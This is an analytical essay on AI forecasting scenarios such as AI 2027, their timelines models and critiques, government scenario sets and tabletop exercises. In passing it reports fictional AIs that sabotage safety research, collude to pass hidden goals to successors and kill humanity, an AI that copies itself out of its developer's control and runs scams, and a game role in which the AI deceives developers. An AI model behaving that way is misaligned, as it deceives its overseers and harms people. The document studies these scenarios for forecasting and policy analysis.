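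The authors added the second, more hopeful ending after finishing the first. They wanted to show which decisions might separate success from failure, and they worried that a single ending would make them look too confident. They also tried to write a version in which the world took much longer to make AI safe, but could not think of international politics they found realistic. In the hopeful ending they published, a delay of a few months turns out to be enough to make AI safe.

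### The story

In 2025, AI agents are impressive but unreliable, and a fictional American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. China brings its best researchers together in 2026, and in February 2027 its spies steal the weights (the file needed to run a copy) of OpenBrain's best model. By March, OpenBrain has an AI that can do everything its best programmers do. Each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, and within about a year the newest systems are far better than people at every cognitive task. OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AIs have goals of their own and are sabotaging safety research. Someone leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, which the authors considered more likely, OpenBrain carries on. The AIs give their successors the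 same goals, and the United States and China sign a deal that secretly serves the AIs of both countries. Robots build an economy that no longer needs people, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of developing AI, which works, and humanity survives, though a very small group may end up holding power.

### The year, the medians and the probability

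The scenario's main events take place in 2027, which was also roughly Kokotajlo's median date for AGI when the team began writing. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was about 2031. The whole team still thought 2027 was the single most likely year, or close to it.

The most likely year can be earlier than the median, because there are many more ways for AGI to come late than early. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, and spreads the other 50% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* gives a similar explanation. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread public unrest each have a 30% chance, a writer who picks the more likely outcome each time will leave out all three. But if the three are independent,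 the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

The full story is much less likely than AGI in 2027. Lifland recalled that the team gave perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AIs have in the story. He also puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%. If these two are independent, the chance of both is below 10%, before considering the theft, the leaked memo or the vote. He said the team aimed to make the story as plausible as possible at that level of detail.

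### What detail does to a forecast

If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance given that the earlier ones happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 20 such steps it is 12%, and with 50 it is 0.5%. But Lifland says detail also makes a scenario feel more pressing and real than an argument does.

The probability of each step has to be estimated given that the earlier ones happened. A critic who instead multiplies the steps' separate probabilities will make the story look less likely than it is. For example, Lifland thinks that early automation of coding and a fast takeoff tend to go together, since both would happen if AI needs relatively little extra computing power and research to improve. Suppose each has a 50% chance. If they were independent, the chance of both would be 25%, but if a fast takeoff has an 80% chance given early automation, the chance of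 both is 40%.

Always choosing the most likely next step also produces a future that is too normal. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who always chooses the most likely step will never include such an event, but over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 there would be a 63% chance of at least one. He thinks the team probably should have included more of them, although critics could easily have attacked each one.

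A false detail may barely weaken the central claim. Suppose the claim has a 40% chance of being true if some detail is true and a 35% chance if it is false, and the detail itself has a 20% chance of being true. The claim then has a 36% chance overall, which drops to 35% if the detail turns out to be false. The biological weapon is this kind of detail, because AIs that already controlled the economy and the armed forces would have other options. But if the claim has a 40% chance when the detail is true and only 5% when it is false, and the detail has a 50% chance of being true, then learning that the detail is false lowers the claim's chance from 22.5% to 5%. The assumption that AI will greatly speed up AI research is much closer to this second kind, because without it superintelligence does not arrive within a year of automated coding.

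### The timelines model

In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist, published the most thorough criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. It examines the code behind the forecast of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of the team's two models starts from METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which it sets at 15 minutes, doubling every 4.5 months. The model extends this trend until it reaches the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland set this at 10 years of human work, and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic at six weeks. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant and a 45% chance that growth is "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In the superexponential case, the time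 needed for *n* doublings is

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

This never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* is. The table shows the effect. It counts a year as 2,000 working hours and leaves out the extra speed-up that the model adds for AI's help with research.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
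| 15 minutes | 6 weeks | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

In the last column, an AI that starts 60 billion times further behind arrives only eight months later. Peter Johnson, another critic, found this problem by trying that starting value in the code. He said that in the model even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The AI Futures Project admitted it had built the curve in a "quick-and-dirty" way, but said nobody should apply it to such starting points.

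titotal's main objection was that almost nothing justified this particular curve. He fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points and found hardly any difference in how well they matched the past. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a few months. He then drew six curves that each fit the data if the reader accepts a plausible reason for ignoring some points, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

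In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data and that its argument had been underdeveloped, but it defended the assumption that growth in AI's time horizon will accelerate. It argued that an AI better than people at everything could complete tasks of any human length, so its horizon would be infinite, which steady doubling never reaches. It also argued that going from 1,000-year projects to 2,000-year ones requires few new skills, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute ones requires many. Lifland has since raised his weight on accelerating growth to 90%. These are reasonable arguments that growth will speed up eventually, but they are little help in judging whether it will do so in 2027 or 2047.

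Other criticisms led to corrections. titotal ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI research in 2022 was progressing at about 0.6 times the speed it would have without AI, which is absurd. The cause was a bug in how the model interpolated AI's effect on research speed. The model assumed that AI sped up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, and it calculated the halfway value as √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the factor above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Fixing this made the median date nine months later.

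titotal also discovered that a graph on the website and on social media, which Alexander had called "AI 2027's prediction", did not come from the model. The AI Futures Project apologised, found another bug in the code that drew the curve, and published a corrected version. It argued that the error had weakened its case, because the false curve rose faster in 2025 than the model did and made new results look less impressive by comparison.

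The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. Their corrections and a few smaller ones moved the model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and reduced the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The corrections made the story's date much less likely under the model, but did not show that it was implausible.

The second model, which the team preferred, starts with the date when AI will match the best humans on the RE-Bench benchmark. The write-up presented a curve fitted to past scores, but the code used the forecasters' own estimates. The team replied that adjusting a fitted curve by judgement is good practice, and made the text clearer. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that much of the apparent modelling was judgement, which readers could easily have missed.

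titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on the model. The project answered that people can't avoid betting on a date. Someone who enrols in law school, for example, is already assuming that AGI will not soon make the degree worthless. Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised the critique's quality, while *The practical value of flawed models* objects that titotal was far more confident about this philosophical conclusion than about the technical questions.

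### The year after automated coding

Steve Newman objected to how fast AI 2027 has research progress after AI automates coding. The takeoff forecast estimates that reaching superintelligence would take people about a hundred years of research without AI's help, but the story fits this into about a year. Newman pointed out that nearly every part of the work would have to speed up enormously. If 90% of it became 250 times faster and the other 10% did not change, the work as a whole would be less than ten times faster (1/(0.1 + 0.9/250) ≈ 9.7).

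The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which argues that once AI is better than the best researchers at everything, the remaining bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Greenblatt thinks that choosing and designing experiments better could make the same computing power more than 100 times as useful. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* adds in support that about half of AI scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms. But computing power was also growing quickly during that time, so those improvements do not show how far research could go without more of it. That question is the central disagreement about the scenario's speed, and the corrections to the timelines model do not affect it.

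### Forecast or fiction

Other critics objected to the format. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review, argues that readers can take the work either as a forecast or as speculative fiction meant to persuade them of its authors' beliefs about the end of the world, and recommends it as both. titotal had no objection to rough models or to science fiction, but thought that combining them gave the story unearned authority. The list of reviewers adds to this impression of authority. It includes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who also criticises the format and said he had read only a little of the draft. The project says it sent him the whole website. Davies's *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports* complains that the scenario repeatedly cites reports that do not support its predictions.

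The AI 2027 team replies that their front page described the story as a "best guess" and compared the work to predicting a third world war. Armed forces rehearse an invasion of Taiwan without expecting a real one to match the rehearsal. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and their median estimates were later. They also added a warning that the timelines forecast relies heavily on intuition.

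These notes came more than seven months after the scenario reached most of its audience. In a comment under titotal's critique, Lifland had said he hesitated to add such a warning because he feared outsiders would dismiss a forecast he considered quite informative. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. He told AXRP that the title had drawn more attention to the date than the team expected.

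The team had also hoped that critics would write their own scenarios, and offered $2,500 for good ones, but Lifland was disappointed with the results. With few other detailed scenarios to compare it with, readers may give *AI 2027* more weight than a single scenario deserves.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

On 31 December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model did. The authors' own medians moved less, because they had never relied on the model alone. Kokotajlo's median became late 2029 for full coding automation and moved from 2028 to 2030 for AGI. Lifland's became 2032 for coding and 2035 for AGI. His coding forecast shifted by more than the two years between his old date of 2030 and his new one, because the old date was for a superhuman coder and the new one is for an "automated coder",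 which is easier to achieve.

Some journalists misreported these changes. In January 2026 the project published a clarification, which Longterm Wiki summarises, that the authors had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. According to Lifland, the most likely year had moved only to 2028 or 2029, and Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance by the end of 2027. The medians moved further, partly because the authors expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow in the 2030s, so AGI could take much longer if it does not arrive before then.

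In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for full coding automation earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This brought it back to the year he had given for a superhuman coder when *AI 2027* came out. Lifland had already told AXRP that the team might move its dates earlier because of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model and the rapid growth in revenue from Anthropic's coding tool. It is a good sign that Kokotajlo has revised his forecast in both directions, but a median that moves by well over a year in a few months is not precise enough to plan around.

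### The authors' own grades

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the story's first months with what actually happened. For each quantity they estimated a "pace", where 100% means progress was as fast as in the story and 50% means it was half as fast.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified score, mid-2025 (72% at the start) | 85% | 74.5% |
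| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They concluded that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

Pace is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A pace of 65% does not mean that 65% of the predictions came true, or that the scenario has a 65% chance of coming true. Pace is mainly useful for adjusting the scenario's dates. The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after publication. At a pace of 65%, these become 21/0.65 = 32 months and 33/0.65 = 51 months.

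| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they adjusted the dates for 65% to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation also assumes that the same ratio will hold after AI takes over the research. The 2025 data can't test that assumption because the takeoff hasn't started.

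The result also depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concern computing power. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, the two fastest paces in the table. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged by category, because they consider computing power less informative than what AI can do with it. Their reason is sensible, and their method gives between 58% and 66%, which makes their own forecast look worse.

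The time horizon is harder to grade because the result depends on which forecast is used. METR's measurements rose at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the story's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve the team published. Most readers saw only the published curve, so an outside grader would probably have chosen 0.66.

The evidence is weakest for the most important prediction, how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project had to estimate both the forecast and the outcome itself. After publication, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took longer when they could use AI tools, so the project lowered its estimate for early 2025. It says its estimate for late 2025 is now about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. This measure scored only 17%, which Lifland told Second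 Thoughts mostly reflects the lower starting point rather than slow progress since then. Even so, the lack of good data on this question matters more than the 65% figure for judging whether the takeoff is on schedule.

The qualitative grades are more generous. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that the passages on how companies train AI were already true when they published them. Other predictions would be hard to get wrong because they use words such as "frequently" and "many companies". The clearest miss was the prediction about the leading company's head start, which Max Harms had objected to within weeks of publication. The authors replied that even a small lead would become a large one once AI was doing the research, a claim that remains untested.

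### What an independent grading would need

To grade AI 2027 fairly, someone outside the team would first list every checkable statement in the story, before looking up the results. They would mark which statements were already true in April 2025 and which ones the central claim depends on, so that neither side could decide afterwards that an error was unimportant. They would also need a fixed rule for calculating pace and an outside measure of how much AI speeds up research. Most of the story can't be given Brier scores, because it doesn't attach probabilities to individual events.

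The grade would be more informative alongside other forecasts for the same period. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI analysed, also expected too much progress on SWE-Bench Verified, but they underestimated revenue by much more than *AI 2027* did. For the years after 2025, a grader could compare the story with *My AI Predictions for 2027*, in which a sceptic predicts that AI will not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027. The grader would first have to define "meaningfully", ideally with both sides and well before that date.

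Jan Kulveit has bet that *AI 2027* will prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kulveit pays $800 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right, so the bet makes sense for him only if he gives *AI 2027* less than a one-in-nine chance of doing as well. The older scenario is a demanding comparison because, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo got almost everything right, although Alexander, who wrote that assessment, also worked on *AI 2027*. The judges will come from a group that includes Tetlock, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the three best AI systems available in April 2028. They have no agreed scoring rule, so they will first have to decide how to compare the scenarios' accuracy.

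## Scenario sets and tabletop exercises

*AI 2027* follows one future in great detail. In scenario planning, a team describes several futures without predicting that any of them will happen. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes the method as judging strategies across several plausible futures, and recommends it because neither AI experts nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably. The aim is to find a plan that works tolerably well in all of the futures, or at least to learn in which ones the plan would fail.

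*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to Herman Kahn, who worked at the research organisation RAND in the 1960s. The oil company Shell made it famous by coming through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its rivals. The best-known account of this success is by Pierre Wack, who had led Shell's scenario work. Nobody knows how Shell would have done without the scenarios, and companies that wrote scenarios and then did badly have little reason to publish an account of it.

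In the usual procedure, a team chooses the most important uncertainties, combines their possible outcomes, writes a story for each combination worth keeping, and tests its plans against every story.

### From 512 combinations to ten endings

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Each scenario has two endings.

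The team began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, then kept nine, leaving out those it saw mainly as causes or results of others. It turned each into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, will agree on binding limits. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers.

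To reduce this number, the Centre for Future Generations excluded futures with any of these combinations:

- An escalating US–China race without automated AI research, because the team thought governments would not race for slower gains.
- Neither automated AI research nor a reliable way to align AI with its developers' goals, because alignment matters less if AI stays weak.
- Powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, without large-scale misuse. The team considered this plausible but less relevant to policymakers.
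- One developer at least a year ahead of all others, a US lead over China of less than a year, and no international agreement. The team thought these could not all be true.

The first two rules leave 5/8 of the combinations, the third leaves 3/4 of those, and the fourth leaves 7/8 of what remains, or 210 combinations. Most of the selection rested on judgement, because the team cut these 210 to about ten by grouping similar futures and deciding which ones policymakers most needed to see.

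Some of these choices are questionable. Under the team's own definitions, the fourth combination is possible if the leading developer is Chinese. Excluding it removes a future in which China is a year ahead, which a European government might well want to prepare for. The third rule removes a future in which powerful open models are harmless, so a reader who sees only the finished set may conclude that such models usually lead to disaster.

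The scenario "Plateau" has two endings that branch from one event. In 2027, a fictional company trains a model with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In the first ending, the model is only slightly better, AI shares fall, and AI becomes a useful everyday tool. In the second, the model is much better. A rival matches it four months later and lets anyone download its version, outsiders remove the safeguards, and criminals use the model for a wave of automated hacking. A government that had prepared only for a fall in AI investment would be poorly prepared for the second ending.

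The other four scenarios are "Big AI", "Diplomacy", "Arms race" and "Take-off". In "Big AI", a few companies dominate. In "Diplomacy", governments begin to cooperate after an AI copies itself out of its developer's control and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams and theft.

Twenty outside experts gave feedback on the drafts. The "Arms race" scenario originally ended in war, but some experts thought a long, tense rivalry was also plausible, so the team wrote both endings. The experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, and the team used computing forecasts from *AI 2027* as an upper limit for its own, so agreement between the two works is not independent evidence.

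### The UK government's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios that British officials wrote in 2023 and published in 2025. More than 70 experts contributed to the original set. It started from five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. Officials cut these to 13 by checking which outcomes could plausibly occur together, and experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative.

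The 2026 version scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5: AI capability, the distribution of models and access to them, security, adoption, job displacement and global cooperation. Officials rewrote all the stories and added a new one, "Augmented Growth", to balance risks with opportunities.

| Scenario | AI compared with people by 2030 | Jobs | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses limited to certain roles and sectors | Defences contain most harms |
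| Open Frontier | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Considerable losses | Widespread malicious use |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Some losses, many new roles | Mostly secure, with shared standards |
| Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Widespread losses | Generally safe |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread losses | AI systems with hidden goals |

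The stories leave out any action by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies in each one. A department might test a scheme to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI. In Slow Burn a small scheme would probably be enough, and in Augmented Growth there would be new jobs to train for. In Transformation Economy, AI might take over the jobs people were training for before they finished their courses, and the government would struggle to pay for the scheme because most of the profits from AI would go abroad. Officials might respond by preparing income support that starts automatically if unemployment passes a set level.

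The test reveals this weakness but can't show whether it is worth fixing. Suppose the preparations cost £1 billion, save £5 billion in Transformation Economy, and save nothing in the other four scenarios. They are worthwhile only if Transformation Economy is more than 20% likely, and the officials still have to judge whether it is.

### Likelihood without numbers

Neither set gives probabilities. The Government Office for Science says that estimating likelihoods is outside its report's scope, and that calculating probabilities cannot remove deep uncertainty. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it.

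Both nevertheless make claims about likelihood. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* calls futures without disruption "unlikely", and its press release has the stronger headline *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*. The press release points out that every scenario involves major change. But the team chose the scenarios and discarded any it found implausible or irrelevant, so the agreement among them mostly reflects what the team already believed.

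The scoring in the British set reflects a similar judgement. Even the lowest score for capability means AI that is substantially better than today's, so none of the scenarios can describe a halt in progress. The report also expects rapid adoption "in most futures", but officials and experts picked the stories for their variety, so the number that share a feature doesn't measure how likely it is. A reader who treats all five as equally likely would give Take-Off a 20% chance. Splitting Slow Burn into two stories would lower that to 17% without any change in the prospects for AI.

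Events can still favour one scenario over another if the scenarios include numbers. The Centre for Future Generations estimated scores on RE-Bench, the test of AI research skills, starting from 0.75 in 2024. It assumed gains of about 0.05 to 0.1 at a time in its gradual scenarios and a score of 1.21 by the end of 2025 in "Take-off". The result Epoch AI used for the AI Digest survey was 1.13, much closer to "Take-off". This is only weak evidence against "Plateau", because progress in that scenario stalls only later.

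Readers often supply the missing probabilities themselves, as they did with the climate scenario RCP8.5. In 2011, researchers published four pathways for greenhouse gases up to 2100, without probabilities, so that different teams could run their climate models on the same inputs. RCP8.5 was the highest of the four and assumed heavy use of coal and no new climate policy. Many later studies called it "business as usual", and readers took it for the expected course of the world.

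Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this in the journal *Nature* in 2020. They wrote that RCP8.5 would require coal use to increase fivefold by 2100 and would lead to almost 5°C of warming, whereas existing policies pointed to about 3°C. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario that year because total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1% of it. This is a reasonable argument for using RCP8.5 to study the next few decades, but it does not show that coal use is likely to increase fivefold. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) said the likelihood of such high emissions was considered low.

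"Take-Off" could also be mistaken for the expected future if departments use it for their most important analyses because it is the most demanding test. Attaching even a rough probability range, such as 5% to 20%, would make this less likely. But some officials would then ignore any scenario with a low probability, even a catastrophic one.

### What imagining a future does to judgement

Psychologists have found that people think an event more likely after imagining it. Before the US presidential election of 1976, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then gave its imagined winner a better chance. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues reported that this depends on how easy the event is to imagine. After trying to picture an illness with vague, unfamiliar symptoms, people thought they were less likely to catch it.

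Scenarios about AI may therefore distort judgement in both directions. A war over Taiwan is much easier to picture than an economy that hardly needs human workers, so a reader may overestimate how likely the first is and underestimate the second. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players of their AI strategy game often refused to believe that one company could become rich enough to control the future. They wondered whether the players were being realistic or simply found this outcome hard to imagine.

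Splitting the future into several scenarios can also lead people to assign them too much probability. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock describes experiments in which experts judged possible futures for Canada and Japan. When he divided broad outcomes into more specific ones, the experts' probabilities for these added up to more than 100%. The foxes, otherwise the better forecasters, were more prone to this error than the hedgehogs, probably because they could see how each scenario might come true.

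Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that AI progress will slow by 2030 and a 70% chance that it won't. She is then asked separately about four main causes of a slowdown, and gives 18% to a fall in investment, 15% to a shortage of data, 12% to a war and 10% to regulation. A slowdown now has a 55% chance, and the total is 125%. Dividing every probability by 1.25 brings the total back to 100%, but a slowdown still has a 44% chance instead of the original 30%. Making the probabilities add up to 100% therefore removes only part of the effect of asking about each cause separately.

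There is also evidence that scenarios can improve judgement. People asked for a range that probably contains some future quantity tend to make it too narrow. In experiments with business students, published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker found that working with scenarios could widen these ranges. He argued that scenarios counteract this overconfidence by using another bias, the tendency to believe a detailed story.

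His finding is compatible with Tetlock's. A vivid story about very fast growth makes that growth seem more likely, which improves the judgement of a reader who had barely considered it but distorts the judgement of one who already gave it a sensible probability. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey gave ranges for AI companies' revenue that did not include the actual figure, and a scenario in which revenue grew fivefold in a year might have helped them. None of these experiments used scenarios about AI, so we can still only guess how much such scenarios change an official's judgement.

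### How a tabletop exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, players create the scenario as they go by making decisions as governments, companies or other actors. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge developed one such game, Intelligence Rising, to explore possible futures for AI and teach people about its risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report findings from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total.

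A typical game has 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play countries, such as the United States and China, and two play large technology companies. A turn works as follows:

1. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to divide its AI research effort.
2. All teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen. They can keep their policy actions or their research secret.
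3. The facilitator decides the results of all the actions together. Each team has a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power, which affect its chances of success, and a roll of a die can also matter.
4. The facilitator tells the teams what has happened, giving the results of secret actions in private.

If the American team secretly tries to steal a Chinese company's model, its chance of success depends partly on its cyber power, and the Chinese team may not find out until much later. The rules leave some questions to the facilitators, such as how to handle a government's attempt to nationalise a company or how safe an advanced AI turns out to be, and facilitators have not always answered them in the same way. After the exercise, players normally hold a debrief to explain their decisions and discuss what surprised them.

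In the AI Futures Project's game, someone also plays the AI systems and can choose to deceive the developers, whereas in Intelligence Rising the facilitator decides whether an AI is safe. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that its game produces fairly realistic stories because each player follows the goals and incentives of their role.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are narrower. The players act as senior US officials advising the president during a crisis. In an earlier RAND wargame, which Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues described in 2020, the speed of autonomous military systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

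### Why the same things keep happening

In games of Intelligence Rising, theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and it often wiped out a team's lead late in the game. Companies repeatedly told governments that safety mattered and then neglected it. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between rivals. In about a third of the most recent games, China used force to seize Taiwan's chip factories, mainly to gain computing power.

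In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy "radically transformative AI", the game's most advanced technology, whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever did, although many of the players knew a lot about AI safety.

This may be a warning about how real companies will behave, but the game itself could also explain it. Near the end of play, teams have little time left to benefit from caution, and deploying a dangerous system puts no player at real risk. Continuing play for several simulated years after deployment would help to separate these explanations.

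Other patterns may also come from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that governments usually reacted late to new technology. But governments had little chance to keep up, because the game allows them only two policy actions per turn and its designers deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in the real world. The designers have since concluded that the faster pace was closer to reality than their own estimates, which makes the finding more believable, though the limit of two actions is still artificial.

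The results also depend on who plays. Teams playing China were usually consistent and took AI safety at least as seriously as those playing the United States. However, none of the in-person games was held in China. Of the 43 games, 21 were in Britain, 7 in the United States, 7 in other countries and 8 online. Most players came from Europe and North America, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. The result is therefore better evidence of how these players imagine the Chinese government than of how it would act.

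The evidence also depends heavily on three people who helped design the game, ran it and wrote the study, as they acknowledge. The facilitators had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the study relies on memory, and the three rarely report how many games a pattern appeared in. Even exact counts would not be probabilities, because all the games share the same rules and many of the same assumptions. For example, an invasion of Taiwan in a third of games does not mean that a real invasion has a one-in-three chance.

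The games are better evidence about what could happen than about how often it would. One game is enough to alert a company that a rival could steal its model just before launch. To learn what causes a pattern, researchers would need to change one rule at a time with similar players, or keep the rules and recruit very different players, such as Chinese officials. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also have the impression that games can greatly change players' beliefs about AI, but they base this on what facilitators noticed during play and soon afterwards. In 2024 a separate study was using surveys and interviews to measure the effect.

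### Scenario scrutiny and *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project also uses stories to test a single policy in depth, a practice it calls scenario scrutiny. The policy's author tries to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the author asks what happens next and whether everyone involved is acting in their own interests. If the story works only because of an unexplained lucky break, the policy probably has a gap.

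For example, someone might propose that the United States should "beat China" to AGI. A scenario based on that proposal has to continue after the victory. If China is only a year behind, the author must decide what the United States does during that year, which isn't part of the proposal.

The project's team found a gap in its own plan this way. The team wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before AI could outperform the best human programmers. While writing the story, they realised that neither country could trust such an agreement without technology to check the other's compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. They revised an earlier part of the story to include an urgent programme to develop it, and changed their real policy priorities too.

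The finished scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the post announcing it, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries agree on a verified ban on runaway self-improvement and use the extra years to make AI safe and share its power widely. The economy still roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

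The AI Futures Project accepts that passing this kind of test is not enough to show that a policy is good. It also warns that writing a scenario in detail can make the writer overestimate how likely it is, and recommends checking that a policy would work in other plausible futures. A reader commented under the post that governments do not always act in their own interests. A president might react to an insult in a way that no analysis of incentives would predict.

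The same people also write both the policy and the world's response to it, so they can make China accept an inspection, or a company obey an order, because the plan needs it to. Outside reviewers can catch some of this, but a harder test would be to let a critic of *AI 2040* decide what each government does after the agreement, and have its authors show how their plan would work under those decisions.

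## How forecasts reach journalists and policymakers

By the time a forecast about AI affects a decision, several people have usually rewritten it. Researchers publish a full report and summarise it, journalists write articles and headlines from the summary, officials put a sentence or two into a document or briefing, and a minister may then act on it. Each version is normally shorter than the last, and writers tend to cut the definition of the event, the conditions on the forecast, the spread of opinion and the date when the forecasters answered.

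For example, the headline "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would give the median date that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collected from the LEAP experts in spring 2026. It would leave out the detailed definition of AGI, the condition about the panel's agreement and the middle range of 2039 to 2065.

### How authors summarise their own forecasts

In February 2026, Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, complained about one of FRI's summaries. Participants in LEAP's fifth wave had forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's test of AI forecasting. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In its blog post about the results, FRI called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress".

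Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to the word "bullish". Some respondents thought the test favoured AI, according to a passage in FRI's full report that the blog post omitted. The test compares today's systems with human forecasts from 2024, and many of its questions are about weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to data matters more than judgement. It also gives AI developers many attempts, so one respondent expected some system to pass eventually by chance. If 50 systems each had an independent 2% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A superforecaster could therefore answer 2028 and still expect AI to be the worse forecaster that year.

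FRI has a reasonable defence. The superforecasters' date was the earliest, FRI's post mentioned that people debate the significance of the milestone, and the full report gave the reasons. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the reputation of human forecasters, and its post does not show how many of them held these doubts. But "bullish" suggests confidence in AI's abilities, whereas the question measured only expectations about a test, and one more sentence in the summary would have prevented the misunderstanding.

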